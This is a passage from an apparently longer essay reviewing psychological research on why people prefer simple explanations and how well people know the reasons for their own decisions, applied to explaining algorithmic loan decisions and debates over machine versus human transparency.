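This comparison counts every clock with misplaced spring-plugs, including those that also have worn gears. To compare clocks that have only misplaced spring-plugs with clocks that have both other faults but no misplaced spring-plugs, we also multiply by 0.8 for each absent fault. The probabilities are then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 per cent for the single fault and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent for the pair, so the single fault is still four times as likely.

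Now suppose that the museum has neglected its clocks and each fault occurs in 80 per cent of them. The single fault is slightly more likely than the pair if we count only the faults that must be present, but much less likely if we also count those that must be absent, because the single-fault explanation requires two common faults to be missing and the pair requires only one.

| How common each fault is | One fault against two, ignoring absences | One fault against two, counting absences |
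|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of clocks | 20% against 4% (5 to 1) | 12.8% against 3.2% (4 to 1) |
| 80 per cent of clocks | 80% against 64% (5 to 4) | 3.2% against 12.8% (1 to 4) |

Ignoring absences is not always a mistake. Out of 1,000 clocks in the neglected museum, 928 would have both timekeeping problems, and 800 of those would have misplaced spring-plugs. A repairer who says "it's the spring-plugs" is therefore probably right that they are misplaced. But the repairer would be mistaken to conclude that the gears and the winding are both fine, because 512 of the clocks would have all three faults and only 32 would have misplaced spring-plugs alone.

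Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested whether people notice this in three studies with 982 participants. Each explanation stated which faults were absent as well as which were present. One explanation was misplaced spring-plugs, "not worn gears or a winding malfunction", and the other was worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs. Someone who reasons correctly should favour the single fault when faults are rare and favour the pair just as strongly when faults are common.

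In the first study, people rated their preference from 5 for the single cause to −5 for the pair. When judging what had caused the observed problems, they gave an average rating of 1.8 where causes were rare and 1.1 where they were common, although they should have favoured the pair where causes were common. Of the 96 people whose pattern of answers to this question the researchers could classify, 43 per cent always favoured the single cause and only 14 per cent correctly switched from the single cause to the pair.

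The other two studies made the absences harder to overlook. In one, a factory has three machines. Machine A takes four ounces of oil, B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces have left the storeroom. Refilling all three would have used eight ounces, so it obviously matters that some weren't refilled. This weakened the preference for a single cause when causes were common, from an average of 1.7 to 0.7, but didn't reverse it.

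The last study described machines that switched between a high-power and a low-power mode, instead of being on or off. A machine that is off contributes nothing and is easy to forget, but a machine in low-power mode still uses some power. People favoured the pair when high power was common (−1.9) about as strongly as they favoured the single machine when high power was rare (2.2). This is good evidence that ignoring absences causes much of the bias. It doesn't rule out other causes, because the change also made the two explanations equally long, with each listing a state for all three machines. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that people may also like simple explanations because such explanations are easier to process.

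Daily life would be hard if people didn't ignore most absent causes. If Alice fetches a glass of water, she is probably thirsty, and nobody stops to consider that she isn't watering plants or putting out a fire. Those causes are rare, so leaving them out does no harm. Reasons for refusing a loan may often be more like the faults in the neglected museum, because many applicants have a modest income, a short time in the job and some missed payments all at once. A letter that mentions only the missed payments encourages the applicant to believe that nothing else counted, which can be false even if the missed payments did count.

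### The penalty on explanations that could fit anything

Another argument for simplicity concerns how flexible an explanation is, rather than how many causes it has. Somebody could explain an apple's fall from a tree by saying that a ghost did it. The ghost is a single cause, just as gravity is, but it could equally have sent the apple upwards or sideways, so the explanation gives no more reason to expect a fall than any other movement.

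Suppose that gravity would certainly make an apple fall, while a ghost would move it in one of ten directions, including down, with equal probability. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, gravity is ten times as likely as the ghost once the apple falls, because that outcome had a probability of 1 under gravity and 1/10 under the ghost. This result doesn't require a separate rule in favour of simple explanations.

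The general form of this calculation, in Bayesian statistics, is

p(X | M) = ∫ w(θ) p(X | M, θ) dθ

Here X is the evidence, M is an explanation, and θ stands for whatever the explanation leaves open, such as the ghost's choice of direction. The formula averages how well each version of the explanation fits the evidence, weighting each version by its prior plausibility, w(θ). A flexible explanation usually has some version that fits very well, but its many poorly fitting versions bring down the average.

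Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, asked whether people apply this penalty and whether they apply the right amount. In their simplest example, an observation lies exactly halfway between a point and a line of length 1. It came from either the point or an unknown place on the line, and was then shifted by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The nearest place on the line fits the observation as well as the point does, but the rest of the line is further away. Averaging over the whole line therefore lowers its fit by about 4 per cent, which makes the point the better guess by roughly 51 to 49. If the line were four times as long, its fit would drop by about 40 per cent and the odds would be about 63 to 37 in favour of the point.

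In the experiment, 202 people saw ten red dots and two black shapes. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower that grew in one of two flower beds, and participants had to say which bed. The researchers estimated how much each kind of flexibility influenced people's choices. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that people considered only which shape was nearer to the dots, and 1 that they applied the statistically ideal penalty.

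Piasini and colleagues also gave a different task to another 201 people, who had to report only which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, so any preference for the simpler shape could only lead to mistakes. People showed much the same preferences anyway:

| What makes a shape more flexible | Sensitivity when choosing the source (ideal: 1) | Sensitivity when choosing the closest shape (ideal: 0) |
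|---|---|---|
| More dimensions, such as a line rather than a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| The best-fitting place lies at the shape's edge | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| More distinguishable places within the shape | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| The way the shape curves near the best-fitting place | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People do apply the penalty, but often in the wrong amount. They reacted far too strongly to an extra dimension and barely at all to the size of a shape. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to features that are easier to work out. It is easy to see that a line has more freedom than a point, but judging size properly means considering every place the source could be. The people furthest from the ideal also tended to make more mistakes, especially where dimensions or curvature mattered.

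Artificial neural networks behaved differently from people. The researchers trained 50 of them on each task. Those that learned to find the source came close to the ideal penalties, while those that learned to find the closest shape applied almost none. People can't have learned their preference from feedback as the networks did, because in the first task the ideal penalties would have earned only about five more correct answers over the whole session, and participants got feedback only once every 100 trials.

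Piasini and colleagues take this to mean that the preference is inherent in how people interpret uncertain information. They also mention a more modest possibility, that people in the second task may have considered several places on a shape because they couldn't tell exactly which was closest. Either way, people did not ignore simplicity when told to. But these were quick judgements about dots, and people may treat reasons given in words differently.

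### Satisfaction that probability does not account for

The clocks and the flower beds suggest that much of the preference is an imperfect attempt to find the most likely explanation, but some of it seems to be something else. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people about alien diseases in more detail. Participants estimated how likely each explanation was before anyone saw the symptoms, and how likely the symptoms would be if that explanation were true. Comparing explanations correctly requires both estimates.

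People rated the simple explanation an average of 36 points higher on a 100-point scale, whether they were judging how probable or how satisfying it was. Their own estimates explained only part of this difference, which was still about 27 points after the researchers adjusted for those estimates.

In a second study, the researchers supplied the estimates, so people had less to work out. Simplicity then had less influence on how probable an explanation seemed, but about as much as before on how satisfying it was. Anyone who evaluates explanations by asking people how satisfied they are will therefore be partly measuring how simple the explanations are, rather than how likely they are to be true.

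One account of this extra appeal is that people judge explanations much as they judge methods for getting things done. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments, with 2,820 people, in which Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman tested this idea. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way to produce some outcome. Some judged which was the more appealing explanation of why the outcome happened, and others judged which was the more appealing way to bring it about. The two groups had similar preferences. In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl says using fewer causes seems "both faster and more effective", whether people are describing causes or seeking outcomes.

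According to the study's abstract, people preferred the simpler option when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had statistics, the preference often shrank and reversed, for both explanations and methods. This fits with Lombrozo's finding that people rely on simplicity less when someone tells them the probabilities outright. The university's announcement, which Neuroscience News reprinted, was less careful in reporting that people "consistently favoured" the simpler option.

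The efficiency account could explain why a reason such as "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" is so appealing. It gives the applicant both an explanation for the refusal and a way to reverse it. An applicant deciding what to do next can sensibly prefer one change to three. But the easiest change that would reverse a decision may not involve the factor that contributed most to it. Under the lender's original formula, a low income did not lower the applicant's score, since income can only add to it, yet a higher income would also have reversed the refusal. People who judge the explanation by how useful it is may not notice that they have learned little about how the lender decided.

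### When people want more causes

People do not always want the simplest explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people associate simplicity with one part of the problem and complexity with another.

Their example is a plane crash. It could be due to a failure of the landing system, or to a failure of both the wings and the engine. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they occur independently, the single failure starts with an advantage of 1,000 to 1. Then it turns out that black smoke was coming from the engine before the crash. Say that a crash with smoke would follow for certain if the wings and engine had failed, but would have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 if the landing system had failed. The calculation is

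odds after the evidence = odds before × relative fit = 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

so the complex explanation is now ten times as likely. An explanation with more causes usually starts out less probable but has more chances to account for everything that happened.

People seem to have a rough sense of this trade-off. Johnson and colleagues asked some participants whether they would be more likely to meet an elf with one disease or an elf with two. On a scale from −5 for the simple option to 5 for the complex one, the average answer was −2.2. They asked others which elf was more likely to develop two symptoms that either the single disease or the pair could cause. The average answer was 1.4, favouring the elf with two diseases. Participants had no figures for either question and used the number of diseases as a guide, in opposite directions for the two questions.

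This suggests that complex explanations should appeal to people more when causes don't reliably produce their effects. If a disease always causes its symptoms, adding a second disease can't make the explanation fit better. If it causes them only sometimes, a second disease might. Johnson and colleagues tested this while keeping the actual fit of the two explanations about equal. In one version, the single disease caused both symptoms 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other two diseases caused its own symptom 90 per cent of the time, so together they produced both symptoms about 80 per cent of the time. Uncertainty weakened the preference for one disease but left most of it in place. The preference was 3.8 points out of 5 when causes were certain, 3.0 in the 80 per cent version, and about 2.5 when causes were even less reliable.

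The preference for single causes also depends on what is being explained. People favoured them more for odd patterns in ultraviolet waves than for good teamwork in a volleyball team. When causes were certain, the preference was 2.8 points for physical systems and 1.8 for social ones, with biological systems and manufactured objects in between. People seem to expect human affairs to have more causes, and they are probably right. It is less clear what they expect of a machine-learning model that makes decisions about people. Someone who thinks of the model as a physical device may too readily accept a single-cause explanation of what it does.

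People evidently don't apply the same preference for simplicity to every problem. Participants in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's 2022 study thought that the simple explanation fitted the symptoms better, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found the reverse. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference to whether the wording implied that symptoms occur independently. Johnson and colleagues also report that when people choose a curve to describe a scatter of points, they tend to choose one that is too complex, and to think that complex curves fit more closely even when they don't. That is nearly the opposite of what people did with the flower beds.

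Complex explanations do even better when people judge ones written to explain something to real readers. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes research that took explanations from Wikipedia, from a website about how things work, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations suitable for a five-year-old. Readers rated more complex explanations higher. The number of causal mechanisms, the length of the text and how expert the writer seemed all predicted the ratings. The researchers suggested that people want enough causes to make an event seem inevitable.

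Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In four studies testing this, participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote their own explanations and rated other people's. According to Blom and colleagues' summary of the results, more complex explanations were generally more satisfying, and extra complexity added more satisfaction when the event had three details than when it had one.

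These results are more compatible with the ones from Zorg than they appear. Participants have to choose between competing explanations of Treda's symptoms, whereas the causes in a long Reddit answer can usually all be true. If someone attributes rising rents to both a shortage of building land and cheap mortgages, a reader can believe both, and leaving one out would make the answer worse. A longer answer might also come from somebody who knows more, so readers may be rewarding knowledge as well as complexity.

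It's also unclear how well experiments with alien diseases predict what people want in practice. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, a study of apps that suggest a diagnosis, notes that such experiments keep people's prior knowledge from affecting the results, but advises caution about them. People who consult a doctor or a lender know something about their own case, and may be annoyed by an explanation that leaves out a fact they consider important.

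### How much people want to hear about a machine's reasoning

Blom and colleagues studied explanations from Consensus, a real AI system that works by logic rather than by training on examples. Given reports of ships' positions, for instance, it can infer that a vessel is fishing illegally and list every step of the inference. An engineer can use this list to look for faults, but it is far too detailed for the people who have to act on the conclusion.

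The researchers turned each list into a diagram of what had led to what, then shortened it with three rules. One rule removes low-level logical steps, such as the step from "A is true" and "B is true" to "A and B are true". The other two remove other kinds of information, and applying more rules gives a simpler explanation. Everything in the original diagram had played a part in the system's reasoning, so participants were choosing how much of a true account they wanted rather than which account to believe.

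The 123 members of the public and five industry experts judged explanations about maritime patrols and weather forecasts. They generally preferred the more complex explanations, but only after the first rule had removed the low-level logic. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common sense or background they didn't need. The experts needed less background than the public. A coherent causal story mattered most, and participants disliked cuts that broke the connections between causes.

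Five experts are too few to say much about what experts want in general, and they rated their satisfaction with the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them make better decisions. The study still counts against the idea that an explanation of a machine's decision should always be as short as possible. It is also more encouraging for a system like Consensus than for the lender's 500 trees. Consensus reaches its conclusions through steps that people can put into sentences, so an explainer can leave out the tedious ones and still give a coherent account. The trees reach a decision by counting 500 separate votes, and the questions behind one vote may be unrelated to those behind another. Someone could still write a coherent account of the votes, but they would have to supply much of the coherence themselves.

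## Do people know the real reasons for their own decisions?

Winter and colleagues think that people add this kind of coherence when they explain their own complex decisions. On their account, a loan officer who says "too many missed payments" came up with that reason afterwards to justify the decision. If that is right, the officer's reason explains the decision little better than the refusal letter from the lender's second program, which had no access to the trees' calculations.

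But a stated reason can be true even when the decision drew on a lot of information, as with the 500 trees and the missed payment. Showing that people don't know their own reasons requires finding out what produced a decision and comparing it with what the person said.

### The two works behind the claim

Winter and colleagues treat their account of human decisions as an established finding and cite two works for it, both involving the neuroscientist Wolf Singer.

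Singer's 2015 book chapter, *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness*, contrasts two ways of deciding. In conscious deliberation, people consider arguments one at a time, follow logical rules, and can hold only about four to seven items in mind. In subconscious processing, many variables compete at once until one pattern of brain activity wins. Singer holds that most everyday decisions are subconscious, and that experiments can show that people's rational arguments for a response differ from its "real" causes. Winter and colleagues need this last claim, but Singer cites no experiment for it at that point.

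The chapter is also compatible with people often deciding for the reasons they give. Singer considers deliberation suitable when the variables are well defined, there is enough time and the problem needs a precise solution. A loan officer who compares a short list of facts with a written lending policy seems to meet these conditions.

The other work is a 2008 volume on deliberate and intuitive decision-making, edited by Engel and Singer. In *Better Than Conscious* (2007), an earlier version of their own chapter, they argue that automatic processing is faster than conscious control and handles much more information. They think relying on intuition improves performance on more tasks than one might expect, though they add that people evolved the ability to deliberate "for good reason". Whether intuition improves decisions is a different question from whether people can truthfully say how they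 decided.

Winter and colleagues treat the large role of unconscious processes in decisions as settled, but other psychologists dispute it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed the field and concluded that researchers had exaggerated these influences. They argued that many studies tested awareness badly or ignored more ordinary explanations of famous results, and that researchers too readily accepted conclusions that matched their intuitions. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a later popular statement of their position, calls the evidence for unconscious help with decisions "scant".

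### Stockings and detergents

The debate usually starts with *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies.

In the most famous experiment in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

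In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled the chance of giving the target answer (here "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent on average across eight such questions. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

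Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by looking up what happened in their own minds. The best evidence came from outsiders who only read descriptions of some of the experiments. Their guesses about what would influence people were much like the participants' reports, and wrong in the same ways. Any inside knowledge the participants had did not make them more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson thought such explanations could still be correct. A driver who says they stopped because the light changed is applying a rule that everyone knows, and is usually right.

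These experiments are weaker evidence about any one person than they seem. Out of 100 students who had learned a relevant word pair, about 20 would give the expected answer, but about 10 of them would have given it without learning the pair. For those 10, "my mother uses Tide" could be the full explanation, and nobody can tell which students they are. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some other factor may often have mattered more than the one they had manipulated. They also admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

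Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested an explanation that raises a further problem for the stocking study. Shoppers may look from left to right and keep the latest pair unless an earlier one was clearly better. With four identical pairs, this rule leads them to the pair on the right. A shopper who follows it compares only quality and can honestly deny having chosen by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that people could hope to introspect only the process. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to commentators, Shanks says that a test of awareness must be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. A question about position may not be relevant if shoppers never compared positions.

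This is a good objection to treating the stocking experiment as proof that people can't know how they decide, but it is less reassuring to people affected by a decision. If a loan officer is stricter with whichever application comes after lunch, the applicant would want to know, whether or not the time of day counts as part of the officer's decision process.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

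Some of the clearest cases of confabulation come from patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described showing one such patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. From another set of pictures, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The shovel went with the snow, but the half of his brain that produced the answer had no information about the snow.

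So people can invent a reason immediately without noticing that they have. The case can't show how often healthy people do this, because their brains are not cut off from the relevant information in the same way.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues looked for something similar in healthy people. Participants saw two photographs of faces, chose the more attractive one and explained their choice while looking at the photograph again. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of those trials. In most of the others, they appeared to accept the face and gave reasons for choosing it. Someone who says "I liked her smile" about a face they turned down can't be reporting what made them choose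 it. Johansson's team called this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

The experiment improves on the stocking study because the researchers know that the reason people give is false. But it shows only that people can make up reasons when they have been tricked, and the reasons they give in ordinary trials might still be true. Johansson and colleagues therefore compared the words people used in the two kinds of trial and found very few differences. This suggests that listeners can't tell a true reason from an invented one by its wording. The two could still come from different sources, since people who are lying and people who are telling the truth may also choose similar words.

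People's confidence also seems to be a poor guide to whether they know the real reasons for their decisions. In *People Confabulate with High Confidence When Their Decisions Are Supported by Weak Internal Variables* (2021), Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to track the internal evidence behind people's choices while giving them false feedback about what they had chosen. People were more confident when they accepted the false feedback than when they reported their choice correctly. These confident errors were most common when the evidence for the original choice had been weak and variable. The researchers concluded that people combine internal evidence with outside cues when they explain themselves, so the reasons they give are neither direct reports of their thinking nor entirely made up.

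This matters for decisions about people, because applicants are most likely to dispute close cases. An officer who could easily have decided the other way may be especially likely to invent a reason and feel sure of it. But close cases are a poor guide to ordinary decisions. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper makes this criticism of research on moral judgement, in which people often struggle to justify their reactions to strange or marginal cases.

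### How many people noticed the swap and kept quiet

Choice blindness would be a weaker finding if people noticed the swaps but didn't mention them. Grassi and colleagues tested this possibility with 64 participants in two experiments. They swapped the pictures on a computer, showed the wrong one for five seconds before asking for reasons, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

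| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people pointed out at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps that people picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unmentioned swaps that people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps that people never identified | 7% | 26% |

With colour photographs, most of the apparent blindness disappeared. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but they later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others who had at first kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that something had gone wrong with the computer.

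Eight of the ten said that they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew they hadn't chosen it, so they were playing along rather than confabulating. This is encouraging about people's self-knowledge but makes their explanations less trustworthy, since it means they will give a plausible reason they know to be false merely because someone seems to expect one.

The results for faces, which most earlier experiments used, are much weaker. People later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. But faces are hard to remember, and people also picked out only 53 per cent of the face swaps that they had complained about aloud. They wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the pairs that nobody had swapped. If x is the share of unmentioned swaps that they had noticed, and they remembered these as well as the ones they complained about, then

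0.53x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.29

which makes x a little under a half. This is a rough estimate from few people, but it suggests that choice blindness for faces is real and about half as common as silence would indicate.

People's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they mentioned the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people had noticed. But their first experiment had usable pupil data for only 16 swaps that people never identified, and the widening on those was not statistically significant. In the second, pupils widened even for swaps that people neither mentioned nor picked out later. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch they were unaware of. An earlier team that found the same widening attributed it to mental effort without awareness.

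Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent detection "conclusive", which seems fair for the photographs but too strong for the faces. The experiments also can't show how many people noticed in 2005. People who blame a computer for showing the wrong picture may not have that explanation when a person hands them a photograph. Swapping the pictures eight times per participant also made people suspicious, and they complained more as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment pointed out the first swap at the time, which is not far from the original 13 per cent, but 31 of the 41 identified it later.

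Earlier research suggests that choice blindness depends on how much people care about the choice and how different the options are. Children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of swaps, and people noticed nearly all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. A loan officer would probably notice if somebody swapped a clear approval for a clear refusal.

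### People who could report how they chose

None of these experiments measures how accurate people are when nobody is deceiving them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in five studies with 1,144 people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*.

Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. One home rates 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, and another rates 0.4 and 0.9. Their values are

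0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.66

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

so this person would normally choose the first home. The researchers worked backwards from the 100 choices to the weights that best accounted for them. They then compared these fitted weights with the weights that people said they had used. This is the same kind of formula as the lender's, fitted to a person's decisions.

The researchers also allowed for shortcuts. A person might use a single attribute, give several attributes equal weight, or consider which home was better on each attribute but not by how much. Only about 40 per cent of participants weighed everything without a shortcut.

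A correlation of 1 would mean that stated and fitted weights rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

| Choices | Average correlation, people reporting their own weights | Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | Average correlation, observers |
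|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, the same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

Nisbett and Wilson's best argument was their finding that participants explained themselves no better than outsiders could. In the comparison with observers, people did clearly better than outsiders who had seen every choice they made, which counters that argument, at least for these choices. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but they accept that people might instead have relied on other knowledge about themselves, such as remembering that they have always hated small flats. The difference matters little to someone who needs a true reason.

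The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Senior academics were further off than graduate students.

About half the people choosing homes used just one attribute. For them, "I went for the biggest one" could be a complete and accurate account of how they chose, at the level of detail most listeners want. For many of these people, the simple reason wasn't a simplification of something much larger, which contradicts Winter and colleagues' assumption that it must be. A readily available simple reason is also more likely to be true when the decision was simple, so preferring simple explanations does less harm in such cases.

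People were worse at describing the shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. So an officer's belief in their own self-awareness is weak evidence that the reasons they give are correct.

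The conditions also made it easier for people to know their own reasons. Each option appeared in a neat table, people had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it. People choosing a real home don't usually have nine ratings to compare. In a real decision about a person, an officer may respond to an accent or a surname that isn't in any table, and may not want to know it or admit it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their results are encouraging about an officer who weighs income against missed payments, but they provide almost no evidence about prejudice.

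### Elaborate reasons for simple decisions

Winter and colleagues worry about simple reasons for complex decisions, but people also mistakenly give complex reasons for simple ones. In the 2003 paper *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Mandeep Dhami studied bail decisions in two London courts. Magistrates there had to decide whether to release defendants unconditionally or do something stricter, such as impose conditions or keep them in custody. Magistrates tend to say that they carefully weigh many facts about the defendant and the case.

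Dhami found that a very short rule predicted magistrates' bail decisions better than a formula that weighed many factors. In one court, the rule predicted a strict decision if any of three things was true: the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, an earlier court had been strict, or the police had been strict. If the magistrates were following this rule, they were mostly passing on other people's decisions, and their more elaborate account of their reasoning hid that from the defendant.

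However, the rule may fit the magistrates' decisions without being how they made them. Prosecutors are more likely to oppose bail when the charge is serious and the defendant has a bad record. A magistrate who conscientiously weighed those facts would often agree with the prosecutor, so the short rule would still predict the decision. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS applies here too. The study gives good reason to doubt the magistrates' account, but observing them in court can't rule it out.

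A 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a milder version of this error. It compared the weights people said they gave to different factors with the weights researchers fitted to their judgements. People tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. A loan officer might say they weigh income, missed payments, job tenure and savings about equally, when they decide nearly every case on missed payments.

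Morris and colleagues think that much of the research from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated how well people know their own reasons. Researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the factors and adds them up. If they fit a weighted sum to someone who decides in another way, they can get the wrong weights and then blame the person for not reporting those weights. Most of these studies also used small groups of students. The criticism is serious, but the older finding that people report their weights poorly probably still holds in part, because even with better methods, people choosing films reported their weights only moderately well.

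### What reasons are for

It is odd that people explain their actions so readily if they often don't know why they acted. The main purpose of giving reasons may be something other than describing their own minds.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, in the 2011 article *Why Do Humans Reason?* and later work, that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people readily find arguments for what they already believe but are more demanding of other people's arguments. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, Johansson and Hall, tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) with a method borrowed from choice blindness research. They showed people their own earlier arguments about logic problems, presented as somebody else's. More than half of those who believed this rejected the argument.

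This theory predicts that reasons will be persuasive whether or not they reflect how the decision was made, as Winter and colleagues fear. But it also predicts that people are fairly good at finding fault with other people's reasons. A bad reason for refusing a loan may therefore still be useful if the applicant or a second officer can challenge it.

Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people often act from habit, instinct or social custom, without working out what to do. Afterwards, they come up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and may adopt them. Cushman thinks this can be useful, because habits and customs often contain good information that reasoning can't get at directly. For example, somebody who always avoids a certain street may conclude that it must be dangerous. Even if that isn't why they avoided it, the street could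 well be dangerous.

Reasons are also useful for teaching. Winter and colleagues value them for this because people pass on knowledge about the world by simplifying it and putting it into words. A senior officer who tells a trainee to refuse anyone with more than two missed payments has given the trainee a rule to apply, even if the officer's own decisions come from something harder to describe.

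In both cases, a person's stated reason can act as a kind of commitment and help cause the next decision, even if it did not cause the first. An officer who blames missed payments today will find it awkward to approve a similar applicant tomorrow, and colleagues can point out the inconsistency. The lender's letter-writing program explains a fixed model after the fact, so however often it cites short job tenure, the 500 trees will give job tenure the same weight.

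### Whether to ask more of machines than of people

Some philosophers think critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are, and so demand too much of machines. When a judge or an official explains a decision, people expect to hear what the official believed and was trying to achieve, not what their neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this explanation from the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to work at a similar level, and think stricter rules could demand more than is necessary or helpful.

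Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in their reply, *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They identified two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discussed automated transport as an area where this matters. If a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road, "it mistook a plastic bag for a pedestrian" is roughly the explanation a human driver would give. But an engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs to know what in the system caused the mistake.

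The evidence on self-knowledge bears mostly on the claim that human decision-makers are opaque. The studies of split-brain patients, choice blindness and London magistrates partly support this claim, while those of homes and films count against a strong version. Zerilli and colleagues can still say that explanations should be given in terms of beliefs and aims, because the right level of explanation depends on what explanations are for. But a single standard for people and machines is more demanding than it first seems. If people can often say correctly which factors they weighed and roughly how much, equal treatment would mean expecting the same of machines. A refusal letter that cites job tenure without any connection to the trees' decision would not meet that standard.

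Günther and Kasirzadeh's position depends much less on human psychology. It could be right no matter how well people know their own reasons, because an engineer would still have to repair the car, and human failings don't make an opaque machine any safer.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of a model than of a person, even if the model is no worse at explaining itself. The lender may use the same 500 trees on every application, so one hidden fault can affect far more people than one officer's bad habit. The trees are also easier to test, because the lender can rerun them on an altered application without the first run affecting the second. To test an officer in the same way, the lender would have to slip in matched applications over several weeks and hope that the officer didn't notice.

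## How much of a fully open model can a person follow?

Rerunning the trees on an altered application shows whether the result changes, but somebody has to follow the calculation to learn how the trees produce it. Rudin's proposal to use readable models also depends on how much calculation people can follow, because a model that its developers consider simple may still be too complex for the judge or loan officer who has to use it.

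### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues tested their operation count on 1,000 people recruited online, all with at least a high school education. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for a given input. Then one number in the input changed, and they had to say what the model would output.

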